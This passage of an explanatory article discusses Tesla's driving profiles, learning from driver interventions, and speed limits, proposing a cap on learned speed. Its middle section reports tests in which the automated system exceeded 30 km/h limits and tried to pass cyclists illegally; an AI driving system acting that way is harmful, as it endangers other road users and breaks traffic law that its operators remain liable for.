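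Tesla doesn't seem to have published how many people use each profile. The numbers would be hard to interpret anyway, because someone who stays in Sloth may like the setting or may never have changed it. A more useful comparison would be between the profile each owner uses after several months and how that owner drives with the system off. A carmaker with both kinds of data could estimate the preference gap for many thousands of people on real roads, but only roughly, because there are just five profiles.

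### Speed limits

A car can't drive solely by its passenger's preferences, because other people use the road too. In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group reported that Tesla's system had exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels where the group tested it, and had tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). A profile that follows the flow of traffic may break the limit whenever the surrounding drivers do.

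The driver remains responsible. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes drivers who got speeding tickets while using the system, and police in Colorado have released a warning video. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla dropped the name in Europe after German authorities called it misleading. Their objection was to the name rather than the profiles. A driver who thinks the car is fully in control may also assume that any speed it offers is legal.

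Cars that learn from interventions also need to be kept within the speed limit. Porsche's original system always obeyed it, but the learning version could exceed it after drivers had pressed the accelerator. Engineers could prevent this by capping the learned speed at the legal limit, while still letting the car learn when to slow down, how fast to take a bend and how hard to accelerate. The cap would frustrate people who like to speed, and some of them would keep pressing the accelerator, but it would rarely frustrate those who want the car to drive more gently than they do.
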